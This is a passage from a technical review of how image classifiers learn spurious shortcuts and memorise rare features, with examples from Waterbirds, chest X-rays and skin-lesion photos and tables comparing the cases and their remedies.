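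Such replacement can occur even when every label is correct and no feature is spurious. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Ranade and Sahai (2026) studied a linear model in which all the training examples share one informative signal and each also has a large irrelevant part of its own. When the model fits every example exactly, the irrelevant parts account for part of the fit, and the model learns only a fraction $mS/(mS+R)$ of the shared signal. This is the same formula as for a shared mark, except that $m$ is now the number of examples in the whole training set. In their example $S$ is 100 and $R$ is 50,000, so a model that fits 500 examples exactly gives the signal only half the weight it should have. Its test error is 0.25, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. A model that did not have to fit the examples exactly could reach the same error with about 15 examples.

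### How memorised exceptions keep a shortcut alive

Memorising single images can also preserve a shortcut that covers the rest of the dataset. Bayat and colleagues showed this with artificial data in which a core feature always gives the right label and a spurious feature gives it 90 per cent of the time. The spurious feature is five times as large, so the model learns it first.

In one version, the examples contain only the core and spurious features. After learning the spurious feature, the model still misclassifies the 10 per cent of examples that are exceptions. It can correct those errors only by using the core feature, so it learns to do that and classifies new examples correctly. In the other version, each example also has its own random noise. The model uses that noise to memorise the exceptions, which brings the training loss to zero before it has learned the core feature, and training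 then gives it no further reason to do so. It fails on new exceptions because it has never seen their noise.

Bayat and colleagues proved a corresponding theorem for a linear model with very weak weight decay and a very large training set. The model comes to rely only on the core feature when there is no noise, but with enough noise dimensions and a large enough spurious feature, its predictions for almost all new examples follow the spurious feature. Gradient starvation explains why exceptions matter so much once a network has learned the background. This result adds that the exceptions lose their effect when the network can memorise them.

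The same process seems to occur on Waterbirds. Bayat and colleagues found that mismatched images had higher self-influence than matched ones in an ordinarily trained network, which suggests that the network had memorised more of them. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces this kind of memorisation to a small set of units in the network, and reports that suppressing it during training affected accuracy on minority groups.

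Zhang and Liu provide more direct evidence because they prevented the network from memorising. Their artificial data contained many irrelevant inputs, and they froze the first-layer weights on those inputs at their random starting values, so the network still received the inputs but could not adapt to them. Accuracy on the examples governed by the rare rule rose from 55.6 to 84.9 per cent with gradient descent, from 56.0 to 88.6 with Adam, and from 67.6 to 84.4 with Muon, which lost its earlier advantage. In another task, 20 optimiser settings had all scored close to 50 per cent on the hardest examples, and freezing the weights raised accuracy to about 70 per cent. Hiding the irrelevant inputs after normal training did not help, so the damage had occurred during training.

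The intervention did not always work. In a task that combined spurious cues at several levels of complexity with irrelevant inputs, accuracy on the hardest examples stayed near chance even after Zhang and Liu removed everything except the core features, because those examples were too hard for the network to learn. The method also requires knowing which inputs are irrelevant, which is rarely possible with the pixels of a photograph.

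Bayat and colleagues' remedy, memorisation-aware training, does not need that knowledge. It trains two helper networks on different halves of the data, and each predicts the labels of the half it has not seen. A helper that relies on the background will get the mismatched images in that half wrong, because it cannot have memorised them. After a calibration step, the main network trains with the logarithms of these predictions added to its scores, as Fazla and Hashemi's second network does, so the images the helpers get wrong have more influence on its training.

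Without any group labels, this raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4 to 88.1 per cent on Waterbirds and from 54.3 to 89.9 per cent on CelebA, but only from 67.2 to 68.1 per cent on a set of online comments. The method therefore depends on the helpers making the right mistakes. They would make no such mistakes in the pooled COVID-19 data, where the source of an image always predicted the diagnosis, leaving no exceptions to memorise.

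Bayat and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations do not always harm generalisation by themselves, and that the problem is their combination with memorisation. The second claim is too strong as a general rule, because the network in LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem relies on the shortcut without memorising anything. The results differ because Bayat and colleagues keep exceptions at a fixed share of the data and use a core feature that a linear model can learn, while LaBonte and Muthukumar let that share shrink towards zero and use a core feature that is harder to learn. Memorisation seems to decide the outcome when there are enough exceptions for the network to learn the core feature if it does not memorise them.

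A dataset-wide shortcut could make a unique feature easier to learn. A network that relies on the hospital marker makes large errors on patients whose diagnosis doesn't match it, such as a sick patient from a hospital where most are healthy. If one of those patients' scans also shows a name, the formula predicts a much larger effect than for the same name on a typical scan. No experiment has combined a dataset-wide shortcut with a unique feature, but a test that places the name on a random scan could underestimate the worst case.

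### The cases side by side

The first table compares the features by how common each one was and how it affected the classifier. "Loss of core learning" means evidence that the network learned less about the core feature than it could have.

| Case | Coverage | Loss of core learning | Ordinary test, then a test that reveals reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background behind a bird | All images; matches 95% of birds | Partial; a pretrained network learns the bird but underuses it | 97.3% average accuracy; 60.0% on the worst group |
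| Signature of the hospital | All X-rays | Little sign of it within each hospital | AUC 0.931 on pooled X-rays; 0.815 at a new hospital |
| Chest drain | 80% of collapsed lungs in the test set | Probable | AUC 0.94 with a drain; 0.77 without |
| Ink beside a mole | Unknown in training | Little sign of it | 84.1% of benign moles correct without ink; 45.8% with it |
| Source tag on horse pictures | About a fifth of horse pictures | Probable in the older classifier | Average precision of 80.5%; failed on a horse picture after the tag was erased |
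| Pattern on a few images | From 0.002% of the dataset | None visible | Clean accuracy steady; marked accuracy falls after about 10 to 100 images |
| Name on one chest X-ray | One image | Not measured | Average rise of 0.7 points in the label's probability; marked accuracy not reported |
| Pink background behind Tony Blair | One known photograph | Little sign of it | Not measured on other people's pictures |

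How much a shortcut keeps a network from learning the core features depends on how well the cue predicts the label, as well as on how many images contain it. Both the bird's background and the hospital's signature appear in every image, but the background predicts the label correctly in about 95 per cent of cases. Only 34 per cent of X-rays from Mount Sinai are labelled as pneumonia, so a network that recognises the hospital can still reduce its loss substantially by learning from the lungs. A name on one scan leaves almost all of the loss in place, so it can mislead the network about a later patient without having made it any worse at reading lungs.

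The second table compares how to expose each feature, what helps, and who stands to be harmed.

| Case | Test that exposes it | Most promising remedy | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background behind a bird | Accuracy for each group | Group DRO or a new last layer, using group labels | Nobody directly; it is a benchmark |
| Signature of the hospital | Separate results from a new hospital | Sick and healthy patients from every hospital | Patients at other hospitals |
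| Chest drain | Separate results with and without a drain | Outlines of the collapsed lung | Untreated patients whose collapse goes unnoticed |
| Ink beside a mole | The same moles with and without ink | Photographs without ink, or cropping | Patients who have unnecessary surgery |
| Source tag on horse pictures | Grouped heatmaps, then edited pictures | Removing the tag | Users who trust the benchmark score |
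| Pattern on a few images | Marked test with control networks | Weight decay and input noise, which help partly | People whose images happen to share the pattern |
| Name on one chest X-ray | The name added to new scans, with control networks | Removing names before training and use | Possibly a later patient with the same name |
| Pink background behind Tony Blair | Membership inference | Differential privacy | The person in the training photograph |

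The group methods in the first row are of no obvious use for the rarest features. Even if a developer knew about a unique name and tried to balance the data for it, they would have only one image to repeat and no counterexamples. They could create counterexamples by adding the name to scans with other diagnoses, but removing it from the one scan is easier.

### Is a unique feature a shortcut?

The main argument for calling a name on a single training scan a shortcut is that, if the name appears again on a later patient's scan, it can cause the same kind of mistake as a hospital marker. Hartley and colleagues also appeal to the "principle of least effort" that Geirhos and colleagues used to explain shortcuts. The name distinguishes the marked scan from every other scan, so a model can easily use it to fit that scan's label. In the linear model, nothing changes abruptly as the number of marked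 images falls to one, so any minimum number for a shortcut seems arbitrary.

The argument against calling a unique feature a shortcut is that it does not raise the score on ordinary test images or give the network a rule it could use on other patients instead of diagnosing them. In Waterbirds, by contrast, a network can classify most images from the background alone. Bayat and colleagues accordingly compare rare spurious features to the noise that lets a model memorise exceptions, rather than to the spurious feature that those exceptions contradict.

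The difference in remedies also supports the second view. Collecting scans of both sick and healthy patients from each hospital works against a hospital marker but does nothing about a name on one scan. Retraining without that scan removes whatever the network learned from the name, while leaving out one of 400 scans with a hospital marker barely changes the hospital shortcut.

The mistake on the later patient's scan can therefore reasonably be called a "shortcut", but the term doesn't explain its cause well. The network makes the mistake because of one training example, so "memorisation of a unique feature" is more accurate, provided that control networks show the response came from that example.
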